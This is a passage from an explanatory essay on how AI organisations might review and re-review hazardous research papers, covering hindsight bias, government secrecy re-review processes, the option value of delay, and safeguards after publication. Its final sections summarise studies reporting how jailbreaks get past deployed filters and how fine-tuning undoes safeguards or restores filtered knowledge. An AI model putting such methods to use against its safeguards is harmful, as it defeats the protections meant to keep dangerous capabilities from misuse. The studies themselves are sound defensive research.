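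*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) argues that tests of forecasting on past events are hard to trust because later information can leak into them. A model may have learned from text written after its official cut-off date, so testing it only on events after that date may not be enough. Search tools with date limits can still return later information. A question can also give away its answer if the person who wrote it knew what happened. In a hazard test, merely asking about an obscure paper from 2013 could suggest that something important came of it.

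Some researchers have trained language models only on text written before a chosen date. In 2025, He and colleagues presented ChronoGPT, a series of such models for research in finance and other social sciences. A model trained only on text from before June 2017 could assess the transformer paper without having read about its effects. But it would have less training text than current models, and the ChronoGPT models are much smaller than the leading ones, so a poor forecast might just mean that the model was weak.

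A cleaner test would be to ask current models about unpublished papers, record their answers and wait to see whether the research is misused. Nobody could have written about the outcomes when the models answered, but reliable results might take years.

### Writing predictions down before release

A reviewer can avoid misremembering a prediction by writing it down before the paper comes out. The record should include a probability, a time period and the main reasons. In 2013, a reviewer of the first paper on adversarial examples might have written that there was a 2% chance that someone would use the method to commit a serious crime within three years, because hardly any system worth attacking relied on image recognition. An investigator could later check whether that reason was true at the time, whether or not such a crime had occurred.

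One such prediction is weak evidence of the reviewer's skill, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but a larger set is more informative. If the reviewer gave each of 50 unrelated papers a 2% chance of leading to serious misuse, and four did, the estimates were probably too low. If they were accurate, four or more cases would occur less than 2% of the time.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended in 2020 that researchers publish the results and social effects they expect from a project, partly to make them think about its risks before they begin. It compared this to psychologists publishing their hypotheses and methods before running an experiment. It also recommended keeping a record of papers rejected as too risky, including each paper's subfield and its authors' institutions. Such a record would preserve some cautious decisions that people otherwise forget.

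No published trials seem to have tested whether written predictions lead to fairer judgements of past hazard reviews. The Nixon study suggests that they would correct false memories. They would not necessarily stop an investigator from thinking that the outcome was obvious, since hindsight still affected the students at the flood trial, who had evidence from before the flood. That evidence included a memo from the city's disaster commission that recommended considering a winter operator. Similarly, a reviewer's note about a small risk could look like an ignored warning after something goes wrong, and reviewers who fear this may write less candidly.

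### Considering other outcomes

Simply telling people to imagine how events could have turned out differently may not be enough to counter hindsight. At the flood trial, the judge warned 25 students about hindsight and asked them to think of other possible outcomes. Of these students, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the 26 who heard no warning. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a reduction of as much as 25 percentage points, but it provides no evidence that the warning helped.

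The instruction may have failed because nobody checked that the students followed it. Kamin and Rachlinski note that earlier studies were better at reducing the bias when participants had to give reasons why events might have turned out differently, or list facts that supported other outcomes. Rewarding people for unbiased answers, telling them to try harder and warning them about hindsight had not worked. As of 1995, no known technique removed the bias completely. In a later review, Roese and Vohs also concluded that considering other causal explanations can reduce it.

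Anyone investigating a past release could therefore be required to write a plausible account of how the same paper might have led nowhere. For a paper on scaling, the investigator might write that larger models stopped performing much better soon after publication, or that nobody would fund the next model. If a model was withheld and that decision now looks foolish, the investigator might instead describe how a criminal could have used the model.

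Comparing good and bad results side by side may also reduce outcome bias. In Baron and Hershey's experiment, where each student judged both versions of the heart cases, the effect was 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations. It was larger in Aiyer and colleagues' experiment, where each person saw only one version. Many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. The two studies used different participants and calculated the effect differently, so they don't show that the side-by-side comparison caused the smaller effect.

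Hiding the outcome from the person who judges the decision would be more reliable. Legal scholars have suggested splitting trials so that jurors decide whether a defendant was negligent before they learn the outcome, but jurors would still guess from the fact of a trial that an accident had happened. An AI organisation could avoid this problem by reviewing a random sample of its decisions, whether or not anything had gone wrong. One person would assemble the files and remove anything written after the decision, and another would judge the decision before learning the outcome.

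## How would periodic re-review of earlier decisions work?

A re-review is a second hazard review of an earlier decision, done on a schedule or after a set event. It is useful only if something relevant has changed since the first review. For example, a paper on prompt injection became worth reviewing again once developers had connected language models to email. Reviewers have to consider such changes when deciding whether the earlier decision should still stand, though they would have to ignore them to judge fairly the decision made at the time.

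On re-review, reviewers may find that a cleared paper has become hazardous, or that a withheld paper has become harmless because another team has published the same method or defenders have fixed the flaw it exploits.

### What AI organisations have written down

OpenAI reconsidered its decision on GPT-2 as it released each larger version, but it had no decision left to reconsider once it had released the full model. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which the company published in 2022, has a standing procedure for changing earlier decisions. Anyone may propose moving a project between the three levels of disclosure, and the agreement they need depends on the move.

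| Proposed move | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every project member and the infohazard coordinator, who knows about all secret projects |
| Private to public | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public or private to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |

It is therefore much easier to make a project secret than to release it. Conjecture intended the policy to be cautious, because it thought a leak could be catastrophic and irreversible. But one reader of the policy pointed out that requiring everyone to agree makes release harder as a team grows. If each member independently has a 95% chance of agreeing to a release, a team of five will approve it 77% of the time and a team of twenty only 36% of the time. Another reader expected the outside advisers to take months over a decision that should take days, and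 suggested asking them to commit to answering within one month.

Every quarter the whole company discusses how well the policy is working, and project leaders can then update the lists of who knows about each project and what they may share. The policy doesn't require anyone to review whether last year's secrets still need to be secret, so a project could stay hidden indefinitely because no one proposed a change. The policy is also meant to guard against faster AI progress rather than misuse.

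Partnership on AI recommended in 2021 that research leaders discuss a project's possible consequences at several points, starting with the first idea. It warned that a "one-shot" evaluation could give researchers a false sense of security, and said reflection should continue as the field gets better at anticipating effects. It did not set a date for reviewing the work again after publication.

But two of its other suggestions would make a re-review easier. One is to document a project well enough that people can later reconsider the choices behind it. The other is to report how much computing the work used, which indicates what it would cost others to reproduce. Suppose a reviewer cleared a paper because using its method would cost an attacker $1 million, and that cost then halved every year. After five years it would be about $31,000, and anyone with the original figure could see that the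 reason for clearing the paper no longer held.

### Software flaws that the US government keeps secret

The US government has for years used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to reassess its own secrets. When an agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials decide whether to tell the maker, who can then fix it, or keep it secret and use it to break into computers. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the steps. A secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies about the flaw, and they have five days to say how disclosing or withholding it would affect their work. If they can't agree, the decision goes to a vote by a board whose members come from agencies that attack computer systems and agencies that protect them.

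If the board decides to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. If the board decides to withhold, it reviews the flaw again every year until it decides to disclose it, the flaw becomes public, or the flaw is fixed. When the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are using a flaw, board members have one business day to decide whether to disclose it.

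These re-reviews have changed decisions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Ten of them, about a quarter, were of flaws that the board had previously chosen to withhold.

The government has not said how many flaws the board reviewed or kept that year, so outsiders can't tell whether ten is a lot. Ten reversals would be half of the decisions if the board reconsidered 20 flaws, but only 2% if it reconsidered 500. The government also hasn't explained why the board reversed its decisions on those ten. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, infers that at every earlier review the board thought the risk had not risen enough to justify disclosing them. The intelligence agencies don't record whether software makers fixed the flaws disclosed to them, so the board has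 little evidence about whether its disclosures did any good.

The process also has gaps. It exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, and agencies did not follow it as written between 2010, when the government set it up, and 2013. An AI company could easily fail to follow its own process too if it promised yearly re-reviews but gave nobody the job of counting them.

Under yearly review, the board has to reconsider a flaw many times if it stays secret for long. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of one set of flaws, which generally survived for seven years or more before the software's maker learned of them or removed them by accident. The board would have reviewed such a flaw about seven times. AI systems that find flaws quickly would add many more cases. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that the government has to change the process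 because AI will discover so many flaws.

### Patents that stay secret year after year

Yearly renewal of secrecy orders on patent applications looks stricter on paper. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office must withhold a patent when the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security. The order expires after a year unless the office renews it. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 35, §181*, the office must renew it if the agency head says the national interest still requires secrecy. An inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Orders in force during a war last until a year after it ends, and those in force during a declared national emergency last until six months after it ends.

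The table uses patent office figures maintained by the secrecy researcher Steven Aftergood. The last column is calculated from those figures and shows the share of orders in force at the start of each fiscal year that the office lifted during that year.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year's end | Share lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 0.14% |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 0% |
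| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 0.10% |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 0.45% |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0.65% |

Even in 2024 the office lifted only about one order in 154. The Federation of American Scientists observed in 2017 that most orders are renewed year after year. Some inventions may stay sensitive for decades, so the figures don't prove that officials renew orders without thinking. But they show that an expiry date alone releases very little when the agency that wanted secrecy also decides whether to continue it. By contrast, the board for software flaws includes some members with a professional interest in disclosure.

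An AI company whose holds expire unless renewed would therefore need to choose carefully who renews them. If the reviewer who withheld a paper can renew the hold just by signing, the company should expect results like the patent office's. It could instead ask someone who had no part in the first decision to write a new case for withholding the paper.

### Research that has already been approved

The boards that review software flaws and patents re-examine what the government has withheld. AI organisations would also need to re-examine papers they have cleared, which is closer to what happens in medicine and biology.

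US rules used to require institutional review boards to re-examine most ongoing studies of human subjects at least once a year. A revision known as the 2018 requirements dropped the yearly review for most low-risk studies, and for studies with only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up left. A board can still require a yearly review if it gives a reason. Regulators wanted boards to spend less time on paperwork for studies that were unlikely to hurt anyone.

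The 2018 rule exempts low-risk studies from re-review, which is sensible when a study's risk comes mostly from its own procedures. A survey that was harmless in its first year will probably be harmless in its third. The risk of an AI paper also depends on what other people build later. An AI organisation that copied the rule would exempt papers like those on scaling laws and chain-of-thought prompting as low-risk, and such papers are the main reason to consider re-review.

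Biologists who work with dangerous pathogens have had similar duties. A 2014 US policy on dual-use research required institutions to re-examine their risk-reduction plans at least once a year while the work continued. The government issued a replacement in 2024. In May 2025 the president ordered the White House science office to revise or replace that policy too, so later rules may set a different schedule.

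In both fields, repeated review applies mainly to work in progress. The duty to review largely ends once the researchers have finished and published, which is when an AI paper would begin to need repeated review.

### The board that changed its advice on bird flu

In late 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. One came from Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. The board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

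About three months later, in March 2012, the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full within a few months.

The board had new information the second time. The revised manuscripts described the results more clearly, including the fact that no ferrets had died from catching Fouchier's virus through the air. Board members also heard more about how the findings might help people watch for dangerous strains in the wild. Meanwhile, participants at a World Health Organization meeting had supported publishing both papers in full after a delay, which put some pressure on the board.

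The case is good evidence that experts will change their advice when they look again, even about a possible pandemic, but much weaker evidence that their second answer was better. A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, and nobody can check which side was right. Partnership on AI adds that, because of the reversal, it is unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice.

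It also differs from the problem with AI papers because the virus and the ability of outsiders to work with it hardly changed in three months. The board learned more about the papers themselves, which it could have done at the first review by asking the authors better questions. With an AI paper, the manuscript may stay the same while the models that can make use of it improve.

### How much work re-review would add

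If an organisation writes 200 papers a year and re-reviews all of its earlier papers every year, the number of reviews grows by 200 a year. It carries out 200 reviews in the first year, 400 in the second and 1,000 in the fifth, when 800 of the reviews are of old papers. In the tenth year it carries out 2,000.

A second review should take less time than the first, since the reviewer can start from the original notes. If a new paper takes two days to review and an old one takes half a day, the 800 old papers in the fifth year take 400 days, which is nearly a year's full-time work for two people and as much time as that year's new papers take.

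If nothing had changed since the first review, re-reviewing every cleared paper would mostly repeat work that reviewers had already done correctly. In the screening example, reviewers flagged and held about 5% of papers, and one in 4,750 of the rest was hazardous. After four years this organisation would have about 760 cleared papers, with a 15% chance that at least one was hazardous.

If better AI systems have made ten times as many of those papers hazardous, or about 1.6 of the 760, a re-review as accurate as the one in the example would catch 1.3 of them on average and raise about 38 false alarms. Whether that is worth 380 days of work depends on how much harm a second decision can still prevent. Most of those days would be spent on papers that later developments have not affected, so an organisation could save much of that time by choosing which papers to re-review.

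### Fixed dates

The simplest way to reduce the load is to re-review each paper at set ages, such as one year and three years. From the fourth year onwards, this adds a constant 400 re-reviews a year. These re-reviews happen whether or not anyone is worried, so they can catch slow changes that no single event would bring to a reviewer's attention. If a paper has been withheld, its authors also know when somebody must justify the hold again.

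A fixed schedule misses fast changes. OpenAI announced GPT-3 four months after its researchers published their scaling laws paper, so a re-review after one year would have come eight months after that announcement. The schedule also ends too early for papers that people find a use for only after long neglect. And a reviewer who repeatedly writes "still no worthwhile target" about a weakness like adversarial examples might stop checking whether this is true.

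### Triggers tied to AI capabilities

A trigger is an event, chosen in advance, that sends a decision back for review. Under the existing emergency rule for software flaws, for example, the trigger is criminal use of a flaw. AI organisations would want triggers that occur before any harm, and could base them on the measured capabilities of AI systems.

The best time to choose a trigger for re-review is at the first review, when the reviewer knows why they cleared the paper. Someone who cleared a paper on prompt injection because models only wrote text for people to read could have recorded that reason and asked to see the paper again when a large company let a model read its users' email. Someone who cleared an attack method because only specialists could implement it could ask to see it again when AI agents reach a chosen score on a test of how well they reproduce published papers.

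One change can reverse a decision. The invented figures given earlier for the six conditions for misuse included a middle estimate of 50% for the chance that someone able and willing would use the method. Together, the middle estimates gave an overall chance of misuse of about 0.8%. If AI agents raised that 50% to 90%, the overall chance would rise to about 1.5%. An organisation that considers a missed hazard 100 times as bad as a needless hold would withhold a paper when the chance of misuse is above about 1%, so it would have released this paper before the change and held it afterwards.

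The trigger also has to come early enough for the re-review to finish in time. If agents' scores on a test rise by four points a month and a re-review takes three months, the trigger should be at least 12 points below the score that would cause concern.

Triggers miss whatever the first reviewer did not think of, which is a serious weakness if the original list of misuses was too short. No reviewer in early 2020 could have named chain-of-thought prompting as the event that should reopen the scaling laws paper. A test can also stop being informative once every model does well on it, and a company may have a capability long before it publishes the score. Broad triggers can reopen too many papers at once. If the decisions on 60% of an archive of 800 papers depend on the assumption that attackers can't implement a method without code, one new model could send 480 papers back for review.

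Partnership on AI mentions that a small improvement to a technology with known harmful uses could push it past a tipping point into widespread use. A re-review triggered only by one big event would miss a series of such improvements. The reviewing organisation could also re-review the original paper after a certain number of later papers have built on it.

### Random samples

An organisation could also re-review a random tenth of its archive every year, which would add 80 reviews in the fifth year. A random sample doesn't depend on anyone guessing what will matter, so it can reveal kinds of mistake that the triggers miss.

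Re-reviewing a random sample each year is a poor way to find any particular hazardous paper. A paper has a 10% chance of being sampled each year and a 41% chance of being sampled at least once in five years. A clean result also proves little when hazards are rare. If reviewers find no wrong decisions in a sample of 80 papers, as many as 3.7% of the archive, or about 29 papers, could still have the wrong decision at the 95% confidence level.

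Random samples work better on withheld papers, because so many of those decisions may be wrong. The organisation in the example would withhold about ten papers a year, nearly all of them harmless. By re-reviewing a sample of ten, it could quickly find that there was no longer a good reason to withhold most of them. The archive would include about 40 withheld papers, so a sample of a tenth of the archive would include only about four. The organisation should sample withheld papers separately or re-review all 40 every year.

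### Automated rescreening

A language model could reread the whole archive whenever a more capable AI system appears. If it flagged 5% of 800 papers, people would have 40 to check. It could also look for papers that are harmless alone but dangerous together, which no human panel has time to do. But 800 papers form 319,600 possible pairs, so if the model wrongly flagged just one pair in 1,000, people would have about 320 false alarms to check.

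A reviewer could also ask an AI agent to turn an old paper into a working program. This gives the reviewer a result to examine, rather than just an opinion about whether the method is dangerous. A failed attempt proves less than a successful one, since a better model or scaffold might succeed a few months later.

An automated screen will tend to miss dangers unlike any in its training data. It may also flag old papers because its training data includes reports of what happened to them. That is a flaw in a test of foresight, but not always in a re-review, where the reviewer needs to know about actual misuse. For security reasons, the organisation should not send withheld papers to a model on another company's servers.

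### Choosing between the designs

The table compares the extra work for people in the fifth year, when the archive holds 800 earlier papers.

| Design | Extra reviews | Most likely to catch | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, every year | 800 | Gradual changes | Fast changes between reviews |
| Fixed dates at one and three years | 400 | Gradual changes in recent papers | Fast changes, and papers that matter late |
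| Capability triggers | Varies with the events | Changes that the first reviewer expected | Changes that nobody expected |
| Random tenth | 80 | Common mistakes of any kind | Rare hazards |
| Automated rescreening | 40, if it flags 5% | Familiar dangers and combinations of papers | Unfamiliar dangers |

A mixture of these methods would probably work better than any one alone, since their weaknesses differ. An organisation could re-review its 40 holds every year, rely on triggers for the papers it has cleared, and check a random 5% of the cleared papers (38 papers) to see what the triggers miss. This adds about 80 reviews in the fifth year, plus any the triggers prompt. An automated screen could help identify which papers a broad trigger affects. These are still proposals, and experience with software flaws and patents supports only the yearly review of holds.

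### Objections

#### Cost

Reviewers are already short of time. Partnership on AI described the peer review system for AI as "stretched thin" in 2021 and feared that researchers would resent any process that moved more slowly than their field. Mixing designs partly answers this objection, because 80 extra reviews at half a day each take 40 days a year. But triggers could multiply that workload without warning. An organisation might have to cap the number of papers it reopens at once and start with those where a wrong decision would be worst.

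Re-reviewing old papers leaves reviewers less time for new ones. A first review can still stop publication, so an organisation with too few reviewers should usually review new papers first. The exception is old papers that are still on hold, because lifting an unnecessary hold makes the paper available to other researchers who could use it.

#### Attention to dangerous papers

A re-review may point attackers towards the papers it is meant to control. Conjecture warns that making public information secret can attract attention to it (the Streisand effect). Partnership on AI notes that a published discussion of possible misuses could serve as a "roadmap" for people who want to cause harm. A list of papers an AI company has decided to re-review would be an even better guide.

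Organisations can reduce the risk that re-review draws attention to dangerous papers by keeping the list of papers private and publishing only totals, as the US government does with software flaws. They can also review harmless papers along with suspicious ones, so that news of a review reveals little. The reason for a review is harder to hide when a specific event triggers it. If a company releases a new model and a week later reopens a single paper, outsiders who hear of it may guess why.

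Reviewers can leak withheld papers. Conjecture calculated that if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. By the same reasoning, showing a withheld paper to three new reviewers every year for five years would add a 14% chance of a leak, compared with 5% for one new reviewer a year. Using the same reviewers every time would add no further risk by this calculation, but they would be more likely to repeat their own mistakes. One new reviewer a year seems a reasonable compromise for most papers.

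#### Uncertainty for authors

Authors want to know when a decision is final. A student who has built a doctorate on a cleared paper would have reason to worry if the organisation could reopen the case at any time. But re-review reduces uncertainty for authors whose papers were withheld, because it gives them a fixed date for reconsideration instead of an indefinite hold. The organisation could reassure authors whose papers were cleared by stating in advance what might reopen a decision, and by promising not to hold a later reversal against them.

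Re-review might also lead authors to disclose less. If they write that a method is safe because attackers lack a particular tool, they supply a trigger for reopening their own paper. Partnership on AI had a similar worry about the first review, that authors would play down risks if honesty could get their work rejected. It recommended praising researchers who point out dangers and not relying solely on authors' accounts of the risks when judging a paper. An organisation could require reviewers to choose at least one trigger for every paper, so that candid authors are no more exposed to re-review than others.

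## What can a second review still change?

A second review can change less once a paper has been published, because the organisation can't recall it. If the paper was withheld, the organisation can still release it. Conjecture tells its staff to assume that anything they have made public will stay public permanently.

This asymmetry is a reason to delay some papers that look worth publishing, because a delay keeps both choices open. In the 1970s, economists studying wild land worked out the value of keeping choices open.

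### The value of waiting

The classic account is by Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model in simple form, as a choice between developing and preserving a piece of land in each of two periods. Nobody knows how much either choice will be worth in the second period until that period starts. Developing the land in the first period permanently rules out preserving it, while preserving it leaves both choices open for the second.

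Someone who compares only the average value of each choice leaves out the chance to find out first and then pick the better one. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake. For a paper, the missing amount is:

option value = E[max(P, W)] − max(E[P], E[W])

Here P is the value of publishing, W is the value of withholding, and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the value of choosing after learning more, and the second is the value of choosing now. The difference between them, the option value, is never negative, because a reviewer who learns something can always ignore it, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. But waiting also has drawbacks, so it is worthwhile only if the option value outweighs them.

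Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a paper has a benefit of 10 and a 4% chance of causing harm of 200, while withholding it is worth 0. Publishing now is then worth 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 2. Waiting a year reduces the value by 1 but reveals a share s of hazards, so the organisation can withhold those papers and publish the rest. Withholding a hazardous paper avoids the harm of 200 but gives up the benefit of 10, a net gain of 190. The option value is therefore 0.04 × 190 × s, or 7.6s. Waiting is worth 2 − 1 + 7.6s = 1 + 7.6s, which is more than publishing now if s is above about 13%.

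The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Publish now | Wait a year | Wait if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 + 7.6s | 13% |
| Chance of harm is 6% | −2 | −3 + 11.4s | 26% |
| Waiting costs 4 | 2 | −2 + 7.6s | 53% |
| 80% of the harm would come anyway | 8.4 | 7.4 + 1.2s | 83% |

With a 6% chance of harm, publishing now is expected to do more harm than good. An organisation that had to decide immediately would withhold the paper permanently, which has a value of 0. Waiting a year makes eventual publication worthwhile if the wait would reveal more than 26% of hazards. Option value can therefore also favour openness, because it gives reviewers a reason to make a hold temporary.

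It is realistic to assume that waiting does more harm when a paper exposes a flaw, because attackers may exploit the flaw while defenders are unaware of it. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, makes a similar point about global warming. Governments that wait for better science avoid wasting money, but the damage from warming grows in the meantime.

Option value may also matter less than the basic estimates of harm and benefit. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but made much less difference than estimates of what the forest was worth. In the example, halving the harm from 200 to 100 raises the break-even value of s from 13% to 28%. Reviewers of AI papers could easily disagree about the harm by more than a factor of two.

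### Results that take years to understand

Waiting has option value only if the reviewer learns something from it, as Fisher stresses. For basic research, a year may reveal very little. If signs of a hazard were equally likely to appear at any time over ten years, a one-year wait would reveal 10% of hazards, less than the 13% needed to break even. A longer wait would be worse, because each extra year would add 0.76 in option value and lose 1 to the delay. An eight-year wait would lose value however much it revealed, because even complete certainty is worth only 7.6.

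A reviewer who delayed the first paper on adversarial examples for a year in 2013 would probably have learned almost nothing about its misuse. The scaling laws paper is different because OpenAI announced GPT-3 only four months later. At the same rate, a four-month wait loses about 0.33 and needs to reveal only 4.4% of hazards to be worthwhile. A short wait for a particular event, such as the first tests of a much larger model, is therefore easier to justify than a long wait for unspecified new evidence.

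Holding a paper can also prevent reviewers from learning what they were waiting to find out. In the land model, the owner learns the future value of preservation by leaving the land alone. A reviewer, however, may need to know whether other researchers will build on a result or find a new use for it, and those researchers can't do either without seeing it. Players discovered chain-of-thought prompting because they had access to GPT-3. Internal tests on larger models, or early access for a few outside groups, would recover some of this information, but a small group will try fewer things than the public.

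Long holds are also harder to reverse than they look. Conjecture notes that secrets become harder to keep over time, and harder for staff to keep track of as they accumulate. If another team publishes first, the original researchers can still release their paper, but they can't recover the credit.

Option value is therefore a weak reason for an open-ended hold on most results whose importance takes years to appear. It is a reason for an organisation to learn what it can quickly before release, because only then can the answer stop publication. Later reviews, whether scheduled or triggered, can change only what happens around the published paper.

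### If somebody else would publish anyway

In the last row of the table, other people would eventually find the same result, and 80% of the harm would happen whatever the organisation did. Publication therefore adds only 40 to the expected harm if the paper is hazardous. Publishing now is worth 10 − 0.04 × 40 = 8.4, and waiting is worth 7.4 + 1.2s, so waiting is better only if it reveals more than 83% of hazards. If rediscovery would cause more than 82.5% of the harm, publishing now is better even if waiting would reveal every hazard.

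Researchers who accept this discount argue that a decision should be judged only by what it changes. If a team withholds a result and a rival publishes it a month later, the team has given up the result's benefits and the credit for it without making anyone safer. Zou and colleagues partly relied on this argument when they released their jailbreak method. The repeated discovery of chain-of-thought prompting shows that the argument is sometimes correct.

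Shevlane and Dafoe, who want researchers to choose a rule for the whole field, accept half of the argument. They would consider whether attackers might discover the result themselves, but not whether other research groups might publish it or whether the paper adds only a little to the existing literature.

The row with a 6% chance of harm shows why. If nobody published, the field as a whole would be better off by 2. But a team that expects 80% of the harm to come from its rivals values publication at 10 − 0.06 × 40 = 7.6, so it publishes. Its rivals do the same calculation and also publish. Every team is right that someone else would have released the result, but only because they all reason this way. Conjecture's policy includes a similar principle, summed up as "Don't mess it up for everyone" and taken from functional decision theory, which treats a choice as if it also settled the choices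 of others who reason alike.

No laboratory can make the rest of the field follow its rule. Suppose five other teams could each find the result, and the full harm follows if any of them publishes. If each team independently has a 90% chance of holding back, all five will do so 59% of the time, but if each has a 50% chance, that falls to 3%. In the original example, with a 4% chance of harm, a one-year wait isn't worthwhile unless each team has at least a 71% chance of holding back.

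Rediscovery also reduces the benefits of publication, which people who discount the harm tend to forget. If a rival will soon publish the same method, science will gain most of its value without the first team's paper. In the example, if rediscovery removes 80% of the harm, the benefit and the loss from delay, the break-even value of s returns to 13%. The only benefit that does not shrink is the team's credit for being first, which matters to their careers but is a poor reason to expose other people to harm.

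The size of the discount should therefore depend on the evidence for rediscovery. If a method is already on public forums, withholding another paper about it achieves little under any rule. A guess that a rival will soon find a result deserves much less weight, especially if rivals would also hold it back. Instead of guessing, an organisation can sometimes ask the most likely rivals, in confidence, whether they have the result and would agree to delay publishing it.

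Shevlane and Dafoe argue that even if a government could build its own text generator, reviewers should consider all potential attackers, including the many with less talent and computing power.

### Limiting harm from a published paper

A second review that finds a hazard in a published paper can still lead to useful action. The options depend on what the organisation has already released and who controls the systems involved.

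#### Code, data and weights

An organisation can still withhold whatever it did not release with the paper. This mainly stops people who can't write the code or pay for the training themselves. AI agents still reproduce far fewer results without the code than with it, but this protection will weaken as they improve. Withholding also doesn't protect a result like a scaling law, where the useful part is a one-line formula.

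#### Warnings to defenders

A warning helps if it tells defenders something new and they can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some technologies have only one obvious misuse, so warning about it is redundant. The most likely defenders may also be large technology companies, which are often better placed than attackers to discover the result themselves. Telling the public that any text might be fake may also lead people to distrust true information.

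Defenders may also need to keep their tools private. The team behind Grover, a fake-news generator, used a detector to discard the articles it could recognize as machine-written. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter their output the same way, so a reviewer who wants to help defenders may do better to send them a detector privately than to post it online.

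#### Follow-up work

If a published method still needs several improvements before an attacker can use it, a reviewer can hold those back. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of image generation research, which later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. A reviewer who foresaw this after the first papers could have delayed work on realistic faces while letting other image research continue.

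This works best when one organisation is well ahead of the others. Once a method is public, any group can improve it, and the dispute about rediscovery applies to each improvement. But an organisation may still be able to keep quiet about which published methods it finds useful. Conjecture considers it hazardous to reveal that it has used a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so, because this draws attention to the technique. An attacker who has read a thousand papers would similarly benefit from knowing which method a leading laboratory thinks is worth using.

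#### Safeguards on deployed models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to a newly recognized hazard by adding filters that check users' questions and the model's answers. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that attackers can still get past these filters with jailbreaks that are easy to find, and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has learned it.

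The company has even less control after people have downloaded the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards on downloadable models within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on chosen text). They also estimate that these models were only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones in capability. If so, even a perfect filter on a hosted model would give defenders only that long before attackers could run a similar model in private.

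### Removing a method from training data

Developers could also leave a hazardous paper out of the text they use to train future models. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran a large public test of this idea, with weapons-related biology as the subject to exclude. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments).

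They first used a language model to extract suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. A program then searched the training text for these terms and flagged any document that contained two or more. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8% to 9% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

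The result was hard to measure because someone could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test just by picking the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and in a separate test they scored each answer on its own. The filtered models did no better than chance on the separate test and lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

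The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant text. After 10,000 steps, they still performed worse than the unfiltered model. They resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can do this much could easily continue. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training text, since the biology data and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make.

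The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a summary of a paper that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, reduced this ability, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied text. The models were also small by current standards, and the tests covered knowledge of biology rather than the ability to make anything. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

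Later experiments suggest that developers can do better than removing whole documents from training data. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a 30-fold reduction in computation. The effect of removing tokens grew with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny compared with leading systems.

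Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show how easily an attacker might reverse ordinary filtering. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on text without most of its medical documents. With only 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, about one 200,000th of the text used to train it, the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. When they also interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many. How much fine-tuning a filter can withstand depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in the biology test, partly because predicting medical articles is a different task from answering questions about biological weapons.

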